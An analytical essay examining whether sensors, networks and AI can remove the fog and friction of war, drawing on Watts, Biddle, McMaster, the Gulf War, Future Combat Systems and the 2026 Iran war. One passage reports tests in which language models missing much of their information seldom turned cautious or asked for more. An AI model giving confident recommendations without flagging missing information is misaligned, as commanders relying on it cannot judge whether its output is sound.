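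Practice fights can show whether knowing more wins, because testers record the survivors as well as the losers. In the late 1970s the American services flew F-14s and F-15s over a range in Nevada against F-5s, smaller fighters that stood in for the Soviet MiG-21. Lieutenant Colonel "Shad" Dvorchak, who worked on the data, found that interactions among the pilots affected the results five times as much as the factors the testers deliberately varied, such as the number of aircraft on each side. Some experienced fighter pilots took the same tests as proof that better radars and missiles would decide future fights.

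A bigger trial in simulators, which began in 1981, settled the question for Watts. It tested AMRAAM, a new radar-guided missile that a pilot can fire at an aircraft too far away to see. Crews from ordinary squadrons fought more than 1,200 engagements. The testers found awareness to be "the single most important factor affecting engagement outcomes", although people had expected the missile to decide the fights in which the rules allowed long-range shots. Over many fights, the side with the new missile did shoot down more aircraft for each one it lost, but a small difference, most often in what the pilots knew, usually decided a particular fight.

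Pilots found it especially hard to divide up the targets when four or more aircraft fought on each side. In one practice fight in Nevada, one side assigned no one to two of its four opponents, and all eight aircraft had been "shot down" after 1 minute and 52 seconds. A data link called JTIDS showed each pilot where friends and enemies were and which target every other pilot in the group had picked. In practice fights, F-15s with the link flew against F-15s that had only the help of a radar aircraft, essentially the combination that had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters in the Gulf War without a loss. The pilots with the link shot down four or more opponents for each aircraft they lost.

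This is probably the cleanest evidence for the middle claim. Both sides flew the same type of aircraft, so almost the only difference between them was what they knew.

Watts does not infer that the edge would last. Once the opponents had a comparable link, the ratio between equally good pilots would fall from four to one back to about one to one, however much more everyone could see. The ground war in Ukraine looks a lot like this, with both armies watching each other constantly and neither able to mass its forces. Watts also expects friction to turn up in other places that nobody can predict, because new equipment changes how people fight. He thinks better training or tactics might produce a margin as large as the data link's, although he says this needs testing.

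Air combat also exaggerates how much information matters in war. An enemy in the air cannot hide in cellars or among civilians, and the only aim is to shoot down the other aircraft. Watts limits his statistics to such small fights because he thinks political aims shape whole campaigns too much for anyone to count their results in the same way. North Vietnam won the war even though, by his figures, American crews shot down about 190 of its fighters in those 280 engagements and lost 92 aircraft.

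### Why so few coalition soldiers died in 1991

The ground war against Iraq in 1991 did more than any other event to make the forecast popular. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. That rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which had been the usual example of a one-sided victory. Every published prediction of coalition deaths was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

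Many American planners concluded that sensors and guided weapons had made the Iraqis helpless, and that future wars would be contests for information. Watts himself, writing with Thomas Mahnken in 1997, attributed the outcome to the coalition's better situational awareness. Biddle thought technology had produced such a result only because an army that made few mistakes used it against one that made bad ones.

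Much of the argument concerns the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a map line in an almost featureless desert. On the afternoon of 26 February 1991, the American 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was advancing through a sandstorm with orders to find Iraq's main defences and hold them in place until heavier units arrived. At about four o'clock its leading troop, with nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradleys (lighter armoured vehicles), ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best soldiers. The troop was commanded by Captain H. R. McMaster, who later criticised the belief that future wars would be nearly free of uncertainty. He attacked at once, and in about 40 minutes his troop hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles.

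By the end of the battle, the regiment had destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. The Americans lost a second vehicle to friendly fire.

Some of what happened fits the information explanation very well. The Iraqi crews did not know that a ground attack was coming, because the Americans destroyed the observation posts in front of them before anyone there sent a warning. After weeks of bombing, the crews had learned to run for shelters when they heard explosions, so some left their tanks when they needed them most. The American gunners could pick out targets through the blowing sand with thermal sights, which show heat. The Iraqis were much like the 81 per cent of aircrews over Vietnam.

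But American headquarters did not have the kind of picture Owens promised. The regiment's job was to find the main defences, and it did so by running into them. It could see better than the enemy mostly because of the sights on its own tanks.

Much of the Iraqis' blindness was also their own fault. Biddle points out that a single word over the radio would have been enough of a warning, and that commanders can agree beforehand to treat silence from an outpost as an alarm. The Iraqis made other errors that had little to do with information. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles were the only distinctive features on a flat plain, so they showed the Americans where to aim from thousands of metres away. They also gave no protection, and American crews saw their rounds pass through the sand and the vehicle behind it and keep going. The Iraqis laid almost no mines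 and could not direct their artillery at moving targets. The Americans hit with 182 of their 215 shots.

Other evidence from outside the battle also counts against crediting equipment alone. The US Marines fought with 1960s tanks that had no thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1 tanks and other modern equipment almost always lose to a resident opposing force that simulates older Soviet tanks and uses them very skilfully. The resident force trains on the same ground all year, so the exercises may exaggerate the effect of skill, but they do show that a better view of the enemy is not enough against people who are good at hiding.

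Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the Pentagon, recorded 73 Easting almost vehicle by vehicle, then simulated it, changing one thing at a time. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, reports that American losses rose more than twentyfold when the simulated Iraqis made no mistakes. When the Iraqis kept their mistakes and the Americans lost some of their newest technology, losses rose about tenfold. If the baseline was the single vehicle that Iraqi fire destroyed, a twentyfold rise means about 20 of the regiment's 68 armoured vehicles, which would have been a familiar kind of victory with heavy losses. The version without Iraqi mistakes is an extreme case, however, because it assumed that the Iraqis fought as well as the Americans.

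Daryl Press argued against Biddle that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough on its own, and cited a battle at Wadi al-Batin as proof that Iraqi gunners could not hurt an M1 even at close range. Biddle answered that at least 76 Iraqi tanks there had scored between 4 and 11 hits on American tanks at point-blank range, and that even this poor shooting had knocked out four. Mahnken and Watts complained that he rested his case on a computer reconstruction of one brief engagement. He replied that the simulations took up about eight of the article's forty pages. Biddle has the stronger argument against Mahnken and Watts, because his evidence from the Marines' old tanks and the desert exercises does not depend on the simulations. But the Iraqis made so many mistakes at once that it is impossible to tell from the war itself how much each one hurt them.

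The two explanations overlap. An army that doesn't know it is under attack has lost its situational awareness, and Biddle counts that failure among the errors that ruined the Iraqis. The explanations differ over how easily an opponent could avoid it. Biddle thinks warning is easy to arrange and that a competent army would have had it, just as it would have dug in. He suspected that the Iraqis would have lost about as badly with American equipment. If he is right, the information advantage of 1991 was enormous against an army that posted its lookouts badly but would have been much smaller against a competent one. The fighting at Shah-i-Kot eleven years later, where al Qaeda's men had learned to dig in, supports his view.

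Biddle concluded that it is better to have both new weapons and skilled troops, but that a country that has to choose should not cut training to pay for the weapons.

### The Army trades armour for information

The Future Combat Systems programme relied on the forecast more directly than any other effort has. The US Army wanted to be able to land a force anywhere in the world within 96 hours of deciding to send it. An M1 tank weighs more than 60 tons, so few can travel by air. The new force had to be much lighter, and its crews needed a way to survive without heavy armour. AFCEA described the answer as "striking an enemy before it can launch its own attacks", which would require sensors, a network to share what they found, and weapons with enough range.

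Government Executive's *Fighting Folly* (2007) explains how this would work for one vehicle. Information about the enemy's whereabouts would replace heavy armour as the main protection. Cheap robotic vehicles would travel around the crewed ones and absorb any attacks that still came. If an enemy got past the robots, the crew would depend on stealth and light but advanced armour.

The Army's cost estimate for FCS grew from about $92 billion in 2003 to more than $160 billion, the figure in StrategyPage's *FCS Died For Our Sins* (2009). The vehicles grew too. *FCS And The Sherman Dilemma* (2009), an article on the news site Military.com, says that the designers ended up worrying about how much armour they could hang on a vehicle, and could not hang enough on one weighing less than 30 tons. In the article, Robert Scales, a retired general, says that a "bubble of information" could protect troops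 on an open battlefield. The idea broke down in cities, where people fight at a range of a few feet.

In April 2009, after years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told reporters that he too was troubled that the design gave up armour for situational awareness. He moved to end the vehicle programme, and the Army announced the cancellation on 23 June. It had spent roughly $18 billion.

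Insurgents in Iraq had exposed the flaw in trading armour for information. Their main weapon was a bomb buried in or beside a road, which sensors could not detect until it exploded. While the Army was still designing light vehicles, the Pentagon bought more than 20,000 heavily armoured trucks with hulls shaped to deflect a blast from below.

Information is a risky substitute for armour because armour protects a crew when information fails. Suppose a vehicle meets 50 attacks during a tour, and its crew spots and avoids 95 per cent of them, a better record than the sensors at the Shah-i-Kot managed. The crew still suffers two or three attacks that it did not see coming. A crew behind thick armour will probably survive those, but a crew that gave up its armour for sensors may not survive the first.

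A later RAND study for the Army, *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (Pernin, Axelband and colleagues, 2012), calls the programme the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. One of its main lessons is that the Army set demanding requirements before it knew whether engineers could meet them, and began full development while important technologies were still immature. It recommends that the Army test the ideas behind a programme before committing to the hardware. Blackwell had asked for similar tests in 2000, with an opposing force that tried to deceive the Americans.

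No Future Combat Systems vehicle ever fought, so the programme's cancellation is better evidence about cost and engineering than about war. Still, the engineers who had to decide how far information could protect a crew kept adding steel, which suggests they doubted that information could replace armour. Parts of the programme moved to later projects, and according to StrategyPage the Pentagon had already ordered the Army to get individual items ready for the troops as soon as possible. The modest claim held up here, since soldiers found some of the equipment useful, but the light force it was meant to protect never appeared.

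### Iraq after Baghdad fell

American forces took Baghdad on 9 April 2003, three weeks after invading, and on 1 May President George W. Bush announced that major combat was over. About 140 Americans had died. Some 4,300 more Americans died in Iraq before the troops left at the end of 2011, as did well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

Watts thought the Americans had fought the opening battles of their recent wars with a competence largely unprecedented in their history. But he thought the most troubling friction came afterwards, in turning victory in the field into the political result each war was for. He quotes Antulio Echevarria of the Army War College, who wrote that Americans tend to avoid thinking about how to do this.

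Better sensors don't do much about friction of this kind. In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American who governed Iraq, dissolved the Iraqi army and left several hundred thousand trained soldiers without pay. He knew roughly how many there were. Knowing exactly where each of them lived would not have helped him decide whether to keep paying them. Dissolving the army probably did more to supply the insurgency than anything the Americans failed to see.

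McMaster, by 2015 a lieutenant general, gave the fullest version of this criticism from inside the Army in *Thinking clearly about the future of warfare* (McMaster, 2015). He blames a belief that took hold after the Gulf War, that near-perfect intelligence would allow precise strikes and precise strikes would bring quick victories. War became "a targeting exercise", he writes. The planners for Afghanistan and Iraq then hardly considered political realities and did not predict how their enemies would adapt. His criticism carries more weight because his own 40 minutes at 73 Easting had helped to make the belief popular. But he was also in charge of designing the Army's future forces, and the Army tends to favour arguments that wars need soldiers on the ground.

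### The raids in Iraq and Afghanistan

In one part of those wars the Americans did make all four steps work. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the special operations task force in Iraq, put analysts and raiders from different agencies in the same building. Soldiers who captured a suspect brought back his phone and papers, and analysts searched them at once, often finding the next target before news of the raid had spread. McChrystal's force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, about ten a night. In June 2006 it found the leader of al Qaeda in Iraq, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, by following his spiritual adviser with drones, and an air strike killed him.

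Violence in Iraq kept getting worse. Killings of civilians peaked around the end of 2006, when the raids had already reached that pace, and fell sharply only in the second half of 2007. By then the United States had sent about 30,000 more troops, and many Sunni tribes that had been fighting the Americans had changed sides. Biddle and two colleagues compared districts across the country and concluded in 2012 that neither the extra troops nor the tribes' change of sides would have been enough alone. The raids may have helped a lot, for instance by killing people who would have taken revenge on the tribes. But they had already been at full pace through the worst months, so they can't be the main reason for the improvement. What was left of al Qaeda in Iraq later became Islamic State, which captured the city of Mosul in 2014.

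The result was clearer in Afghanistan, where the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. NATO said its special forces killed or captured 365 insurgent leaders in 90 days in the summer of 2010, but the Taliban replaced them, and most of its top leaders were out of reach in Pakistan. Night raids on homes also made enemies, and President Hamid Karzai repeatedly demanded that they stop.

The Afghan government might have fallen sooner without the raids, though there is no way to test this. The campaign shows that an army can become extraordinarily good at finding particular people, and remain so for a decade, without achieving its war aims. Flynn's complaint in 2010 was about the rest of the task, the land disputes and local loyalties that the raids did nothing to settle.

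### Iran after nine months

The opening strikes of the Iran war on 28 February 2026 killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many of Iran's top officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026). The attackers must have known where these men would be that day. Purely as a feat of finding people and hitting them in time, the attack was extraordinary, and it came in the first large war in which the Americans used AI to run much of their targeting.

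President Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had called on Iranians to take over their government. But the government stayed in power and chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as its next leader. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil reaches the world.

AP's *Iran war enters sixth month as Donald Trump's goals keep shifting* (2026) reported that by August the United States had moved from strikes to economic pressure, and that reopening the strait had become a central aim. Ships had used the strait freely until the war began, so the Americans were now largely trying to undo a consequence of their own attack. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) found that the Iranian nuclear programme remained unresolved and that the war was depleting American weapons stocks.

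Diplomacy has not ended the war either. The two governments signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end it, but the ceasefire collapsed in July after Iranian attacks on shipping. At the start of November, days of talks with Qatari mediators changed the proposals but brought no breakthrough. Iranian sources told Reuters that a new American attack was more likely than a deal (*Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end*, 2026). Two weeks later, Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described both governments as waiting each other out. On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Three days later, ABC News reported that the talks were still stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely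 than in the spring.

Trump disagrees, arguing that the American blockade of Iranian ports is choking Iran's economy, so the United States needs neither a deal nor more bombing. The blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels by early December, and American forces said they had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. The war is not over, and Iran could still give way.

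The war has already lasted far too long to fit the forecast of a quick and decisive win, even though the enemy's air force and air defences could not stop the bombing. That is strong evidence against the middle claim if "decisive" means achieving the aims of the war. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the better-informed side wins individual fights, since the Americans and Israelis mostly won theirs. It also does not show that AI made anything worse, because nobody knows how the war would have gone without it.

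The advantage had so little effect partly because Iran does not need to know very much. A loaded tanker is enormous and slow, and it has to pass through a channel less than 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Even if Iranian crews hit only one tanker in a hundred, many shipowners will refuse to send the next one, so the Americans have to protect nearly every ship to keep trade moving normally.

The strait is one of the most closely watched stretches of water in the world, yet the two sides do not agree on whether it is mined. The American military, which destroyed two mine-laying drones there within a week around the start of December, says it is clear. Iran claims that ships strike mines every day. According to CBS News, independent monitors have had trouble checking those claims, and it is sometimes unclear whether a ship that reports a strike hit a mine or was hit by a missile. The Americans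 may well be right, but the tankers will not return unless their owners and insurers believe the strait is clear.

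## The argument that friction cannot be eliminated

After nine months of close surveillance, the Americans and the Iranians still disagree about whether the Strait of Hormuz is mined. Watts thinks no technology will completely eliminate this kind of uncertainty. Because future wars can't be observed, he argues from three limits that he believes better equipment can't remove. People under stress can take in only so much information. Some of the information that decides battles is always scattered, held only in somebody's head, or not yet in existence. And fighting turns small differences into large ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict its course.

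Watts concludes that friction can never be eliminated and that it will persist "more or less undiminished" whatever armies buy. His premises support the first claim well but give much less support to the second.

### What people can take in

By the early hours of 28 February 1991, the officers of the American VII Corps had been moving and fighting for four days with little sleep. The corps effectively stopped at 1.30 a.m., although the attack was not due to end until 8 a.m., and it never took the road junction at Safwan that Schwarzkopf wanted. Richard Swain, the Third Army's historian, recalled the biographer Douglas Southall Freeman's remark that Confederate soldiers in Virginia could stand almost anything for four days but nearly always cracked on the fifth. One British commander in the Gulf, Rupert Smith, had started issuing his orders in writing because exhausted people garble what they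 say and hear.

Watts infers that the limit of about four days has not changed in 130 years because evolution set it. He concedes that units can keep going longer if they make sure people sleep, so the exact number matters less than the general point that endurance has a limit. Danger also narrows attention. Fighter pilots under heavy stress tend to stop hearing their crew and wingmen before they lose any other sense.

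The obvious objection is that software doesn't tire. It reads the thousandth report as carefully as the first, even on the fifth night. Software can now do much of the work of VII Corps's exhausted staff, such as plotting units, relaying orders and noticing when a brigade is not where the map shows it. When Watts was writing, computers mostly displayed information for people to absorb. His claim also assumes that people and their purposes remain part of war, and that assumption covers less of war as machines take over more jobs.

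The argument still covers the choice of aims. A program could have shown the Americans which Iraqi tanks were escaping that night, but someone would have had to decide whether destroying them was worth more deaths. The decision to stop after 100 hours was made in Washington, far from the tired officers.

If the enemy also has AI and both staffs can produce a plan in a minute, neither commander gains time to think, and each may have less than before. Watts warned in 1996 that a more transparent battlefield might push people to make life-or-death decisions faster and faster. The targeting officer who sped up with Maven, for example, had 45 seconds for each target.

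Software also fails in ways that a tired staff doesn't. In Li and Wang's tests, language models that had lost much of their information seldom became cautious or asked for more. A commentary in Issues in Science and Technology describes the fog of 2026 as "a new confusion about the logic of your own decisionmaking systems". It describes a commander with minutes to act on recommendations that the software does not explain, then turns to a short story on the same theme. These examples illustrate a danger but don't show how common it is.

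Machines have therefore weakened this premise a good deal since 1996, but it still partly holds. Fewer people need to take in the large volume of reports, but those who remain must judge, often quickly, whether the machine's summary is sound.

### Knowledge that nobody can collect

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planning office could run an economy as well as a market does, because the knowledge needed is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbours will pay, and a farmer knows which field floods. Prices let them use each other's knowledge without anyone gathering it. Hayek also thought that some of this knowledge does not exist until a person has to make a choice.

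Watts thinks information in war is scattered in the same way, across both space and time. Crews who have flown together for years know how each of them will react to a surprise, though none of them could write it all down. His best example of scattering in time is the Republican Guard. When the Gulf War ended, the coalition needed to know whether it had destroyed enough of the Guard to stop Iraq threatening its neighbours. People were still arguing about this in 1993, and in October 1994 Guard units with tanks that had escaped the war moved towards Kuwait again. The United States had to send troops back to the Gulf. No one could have settled the question in 1991, because the answer depended partly on what Saddam would decide later.

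Armies build networks to bring scattered facts together, and they have had success. In 2003, Blue Force Tracker showed commanders where friendly vehicles were, information Schwarzkopf had lacked in 1991. Watts accepts that technology may make anything that people can put into a database less scattered.

Hayek's argument also gives him only limited support. A market uses scattered knowledge very well, and an army whose units share what they see and act without waiting for headquarters resembles a market more than a planning office. Alberts and colleagues hoped for something like this when they wrote about self-synchronization. Hayek's argument gives a reason to distrust a general who expects to see everything on one screen and direct it all from there, as some versions of the forecast promise, but much less reason to distrust a well-connected army. Hayek also showed why planners do worse than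 markets, whereas an army only has to do better than another army.

The comparison with markets fails, however, when one side gains by lying. Buyers and sellers reveal what they know by trading, because a seller who hides the goods sells nothing. An enemy gains by hiding and by planting false reports, so connecting more sources can spread more false information. A network also cannot collect a decision that nobody has made yet. It can only support an estimate, and the models that forecast the Iran war were weaker on political intentions than on economics. Networks have solved much of the problem Watts describes of facts scattered from place to place, but his point about facts that do not exist yet still largely holds.

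### Small differences that grow

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a contemporary of Clausewitz, imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it and that it would see the future as plainly as the past. In 1890 Henri Poincaré showed that even three bodies pulling on each other by gravity can move so irregularly that a tiny error in their starting positions grows until a long-range forecast is worthless.

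A very simple equation does the same thing. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat:

xₙ₊₁ = 4 × xₙ × (1 − xₙ).

The rule is deterministic. Starting from 0.300, the first step gives 4 × 0.300 × 0.700 = 0.840. Starting from 0.301, it gives 4 × 0.301 × 0.699, or about 0.842.

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
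| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

If a scout reported 0.300 when the true value was 0.301, the error would be only a third of 1 per cent, but a forecast of the tenth step based on that report would be completely wrong.

Watts describes a model of a battle that behaves in much the same way, written in 1991 by James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of RAND. Two sides wear each other down, and each calls up reserves or withdraws when its losses or the force ratio passes a set point. When Blue started with 830 troops, the results made sense. Blue beat any Red force from 1,500 to 2,696, and Red won every battle above that. When Blue started with 500, Red could win with 884 troops but lose with 1,623, and the winner changed several times in between.

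Dewar and his colleagues traced the erratic results to the decisions about reserves, which depended on how the battle was going. When they fixed the reinforcements in advance, the erratic results generally disappeared. They warned that it would be too easy to presume that real battles behave like the model. Watts thinks the resemblance is at least suggestive, because real commanders also react to how the battle is going.

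The historian Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, argued that Clausewitz had grasped nonlinearity without the mathematics. In a nonlinear system, effects are out of proportion to their causes, and nobody can understand the whole by adding up the parts. Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object hanging between three magnets, which stood for passion, chance and policy. A real pendulum released over three magnets swings erratically, and a slightly different release sends it along a different path. On Beyerchen's reading, this explains why *On War* looks like a theory but does not simplify or predict as theories usually do. The reading is persuasive as an account of Clausewitz, but it doesn't show whether a given war behaves like the pendulum.

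Even in a chaotic system, short forecasts can be good enough. The two columns in the table stay close for the first four steps, and a commander often needs to know only what will happen in the next hour. Watts points out that detailed weather forecasts fail after about two weeks. But a three-day forecast is enough to plan an air raid, and meteorologists have extended the range of useful forecasts by roughly a day per decade.

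In the equation, the gap between two nearby starting points doubles, on average, at each step. Measuring the start ten times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by about three steps, and a thousand times more accurately by about ten. Having to double the accuracy for every extra step makes it hard to see a month ahead, but it does not set a limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach.

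Many systems also don't magnify errors at all. If the 4 in the equation is changed to a 2, both starting numbers reach 0.500, to three decimal places, within three steps and stay there. The battle with 830 Blue troops was almost as stable, and perhaps the ground war of 1991 was too, since the coalition would have won from a wide range of starting positions. How much unpredictability matters in a particular war depends on which kind of system the war resembles, and Watts offers no way to find out.

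The best reply is that forecasting a war can change it, whereas forecasting the weather doesn't change the weather. If Russian officers learn that a Ukrainian program predicts an attack on one village, they can attack another. They can also use their own program to look for moves the Ukrainian one would miss. This is a serious obstacle to long-term forecasts of a war between well-matched opponents, but a much smaller one to predicting where a truck will be in two minutes.

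### How much the premises prove

Together, the premises count against the strong claim that AI will remove almost all of the fog of war. Even software far better than today's could not discover decisions the enemy has not yet made.

Even if friction in war can never be eliminated, it might still be reduced enough for an army to know where 99 per cent of the enemy's tanks are at a given moment. Engineers have never eliminated friction between metal surfaces, but a ball bearing can cut it to less than a hundredth of what it is when dry steel slides on steel.

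This argument hardly affects the middle claim, which needs only a gap between the two sides. Watts himself calls reducing one's own friction to near zero "a false issue", and the data link in his F-15 fights shows that technology can open a large gap. Only actual wars can show how often it does so and how long the gap lasts.

Watts's closing appeal to science adds very little. He says that anyone who expects friction to disappear would have to overthrow, among other things, the second law of thermodynamics and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. That has no bearing on whether a drone can find a howitzer. The second law says that disorder cannot decrease in a system closed off from its surroundings, but armies are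 not closed off. They burn fuel and use electricity to create order, much as a refrigerator uses electricity to make ice. Neither the theorems nor the second law kept weather forecasts from improving for decades.

### Comparing 1940 with 1991

Watts compares the German conquest of France in 1940 with the Gulf War to support the claim that friction has not shrunk. He admits that no overall measure of friction exists and proposes two rough indicators: how quickly each side decided and acted compared with its opponent, and how many worthwhile options each side still had.

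In May 1940 the Germans sent their main force through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French least expected it. On the morning of 13 May, French commanders still thought the main attack was coming through central Belgium. Hours later Heinz Guderian's corps crossed the Meuse near Sedan, and he pressed on with less than two-thirds of his forces. Watts judges that by 15 May the Germans were like a chess player who gets two moves for each of the opponent's. In the 1991 Gulf War the coalition moved two whole corps far to the west during weeks of bombing, apparently without the Iraqis noticing. Watts thinks the coalition's advantage in speed was, if anything, slightly larger than the Germans' had been.

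He thinks the gap in options may have been smaller in the first three weeks of the Gulf War than at any time in 1940, because Iraq could have negotiated a withdrawal and remained a sovereign country. Both winners also let a beaten enemy escape. About 338,000 Allied troops escaped from Dunkirk, and much of the Republican Guard left the Kuwait border area with its tanks.

This is a good argument that even a one-sided victory involves a lot of confusion for the winner, but a poor argument that friction has stayed the same, because both measures describe the gap between the sides. If every army had halved its friction between 1940 and 1991, the gap in speed could still have looked much the same. Watts also chose the two campaigns because they were alike, so some of the similarity he found comes from that choice.

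The casualties suggest that something important had changed. At least 27,000 of roughly three million German soldiers died in the six weeks of 1940, or about one in 110. The coalition lost fewer than one in 3,000 in a campaign of about the same length. Weak opposition explains some of that difference, as Biddle argued, and the French and British fought much harder than most Iraqis. But a measure of friction that rates the two campaigns as roughly equal misses much of what mattered to the soldiers.

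The comparison is more useful for showing that an army can gain a large advantage in information and speed without having much better sensors than its opponent. The Germans had no satellites or radar aircraft, and opened their gap with radios, surprise and officers willing to take risks.

### Whether friction swells elsewhere

Watts's boldest prediction is that friction held down by technology in some areas will "simply balloon in others". Bombing through cloud is a fair test. The F-117 stealth aircraft aimed its bombs with a laser, which cannot shine through cloud. On the second and third nights of the Gulf War, low cloud over Baghdad caused more than half of the planned F-117 strikes to fail or be called off. The coalition's chief air planner, Buster Glosson, came to see the weather as his biggest problem, as American bomber commanders had in the Second World War.

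By 1999 American aircraft had satellite-guided bombs that could hit a known position in any weather. This largely removed a source of friction as old as bombing, at least for fixed targets. From 2023 Russian jammers in Ukraine began sending American satellite-guided bombs and shells off course. Friction had returned in a new form, but it returned because Russian engineers worked on the problem. In Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had no effective jammers, the Americans kept the benefit for about twenty years.

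Watts's other examples are about surprise. IBM's executives in the early 1980s did not foresee that small computers would ruin their main business, and the company lost about $5 billion in 1992. The post box let young women write to their sweethearts without their parents knowing. These cases show that inventions have unexpected effects, but those effects need not be bad, or add up to as much trouble as the invention removed. Watts also cites the Israelis' discovery that drones were most useful for tracking their own troops, a surprise that reduced friction.

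The prediction is also hard to test, because nobody can say whether total friction has stayed constant without a way to measure it. Watts makes the argument most forcefully in his 2004 afterword, where he replies to Owens that he saw no sign in Kosovo that the new technologies had made "even the faintest progress toward eliminating general friction". His own chapter on the data link contradicts that, at least for air combat.

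A better explanation for why friction so often seems to return is that armies use their gains to take on more risk or more work. Given a clearer picture, the designers of the Future Combat Systems took armour off the vehicles. Given faster software, staffs approve more targets. Similarly, drivers who trust their brakes may follow the car in front more closely and end up no safer. A commander can instead use the time saved to check each target twice, so the return of friction is partly a choice. Gardner's version of the claim, that technology reduces some kinds of friction, amplifies others and may add new ones, is easier to defend because it does not require the total to stay the same.

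### McMaster and the vampire

McMaster's *Crack in the Foundation* (2003) gives the most practical form of the argument. He wrote it for the Army War College, with Biddle as his adviser, and dated it 7 April 2003, two days before Baghdad fell. He names four causes of uncertainty that technology cannot remove: the politics of a war, the fear and will of the people fighting it, its complexity, and the way each side reacts to the other. The last draws on Beyerchen's comparison of war with nonlinear systems.

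McMaster disagrees with Watts about how much technology can reduce friction. "Friction, however, is not immutable and technology can greatly reduce it", he writes, and he credits digital maps with greatly reducing the fog during the invasion of Iraq, which was still under way when he wrote. He also describes how new uncertainty appears, because more precise weapons need more precise intelligence and faster ones leave less time to check it.

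His main test case is Kosovo. NATO expected about five days of bombing and needed eleven weeks. Yugoslav troops learned when the American radar aircraft were flying, and pulled over to the side of the road at those times because the radar picked out moving vehicles. They let reconnaissance aircraft see real equipment and then replaced it with decoys, which drew about 500 of NATO's 3,000 precision weapons. Spies watched the runway at Aviano in Italy and reported when aircraft took off. Meanwhile, small groups of police and paramilitaries, mixed in with the population, drove some 800,000 people out of the province.

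McMaster then predicted that even the technology expected in 2020 would not have reduced the uncertainty much. Forests and villages would still have hidden the Yugoslav army, civilian trucks would still have supplied it, and no sensor could have told the killers from their victims. He was too confident on the first two points. Small drones over Ukraine now find and hit individual trucks and men at the edge of a wood, although NATO would have had to operate thousands of them inside Kosovo to do the same. His third point has held up much better, since crews watched a charity worker in Kabul for eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber.

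McMaster also had an argument that does not depend on how much fog remains. An army that prepares for uncertainty and then gets a clear picture has lost little, but one that prepares for near-certainty and doesn't get it is left with light vehicles, distant firepower and junior officers who are used to waiting for information. He understates the drawbacks of preparing for the worst, since heavy armour is slow to deploy and expensive to supply. Even so, wrongly expecting near-certainty is by far the more dangerous mistake, and an army could accept most of what Owens said about sensors and still refuse to stake its soldiers' protection on them.

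McMaster (2017), in *Discussing the Continuities of War and the Future of Warfare*, calls the belief in quick, easy victory through technology the "vampire fallacy", because nobody can kill it and it comes back about once a decade. He traces it to the theorists of strategic bombing in the 1920s. In the Hoover Institution's *Change and Continuity in War* (2025), a question session with students, he said it had returned again. He accused the US Marine Corps of giving up its tanks and most of its artillery because it assumed it could find and hit enemies from far away. He countered that armies now avoid long-range strikes by spreading out, hiding, using deception, jamming, attacking satellites and shooting down drones.

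That list is good evidence because anyone can check it against the war in Ukraine. The vampire label is weaker evidence. The forecast's earlier failures are a reason to demand more proof from the next person who makes it, but they can't show that the next version is wrong. People predicted flying machines for centuries before one flew. The label also makes it easy to dismiss a new system without looking at what it does.

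### The argument applied to AI

Other writers applied the argument to AI before the present systems existed. Hughes (2020) wrote *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* in response to a call for ideas from the heads of an American commission on AI, including Eric Schmidt. He rejected optimists' claims that AI and networked sensors would soon bring unprecedented awareness of the battlefield. He thought the fog would remain and that AI might thicken it. Six years later, the optimists look right about vehicles near the front line in Ukraine, which both armies see better than any earlier army could, but Hughes looks right that the fog would remain, as Kursk and the disputed counts of Iranian launchers show.

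An essay in the Australian defence publication The Forge argues more absolutely that because war is a nonlinear human activity, neither analytical predictions nor algorithmic patterns can determine how it will go. This overlooks forecasts that are uncertain but still informative. The five models that forecast the opening of the Iran war did clearly better than chance. That is far from determining the war's course, but a planner would still prefer their forecasts to guesses.

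*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) is more useful because it examines a particular system, COA-GPT, an experimental program that drafts possible plans. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, accepts that such software speeds up planning and reduces the staff's work, but he worries that staffs will trust whatever it can count. In Vietnam, McNamara's Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which kept rising while the war went badly. A planning program with the wrong measure of success would pursue that measure faster and more consistently than McNamara's officers did, and better data about the enemy would not correct it.

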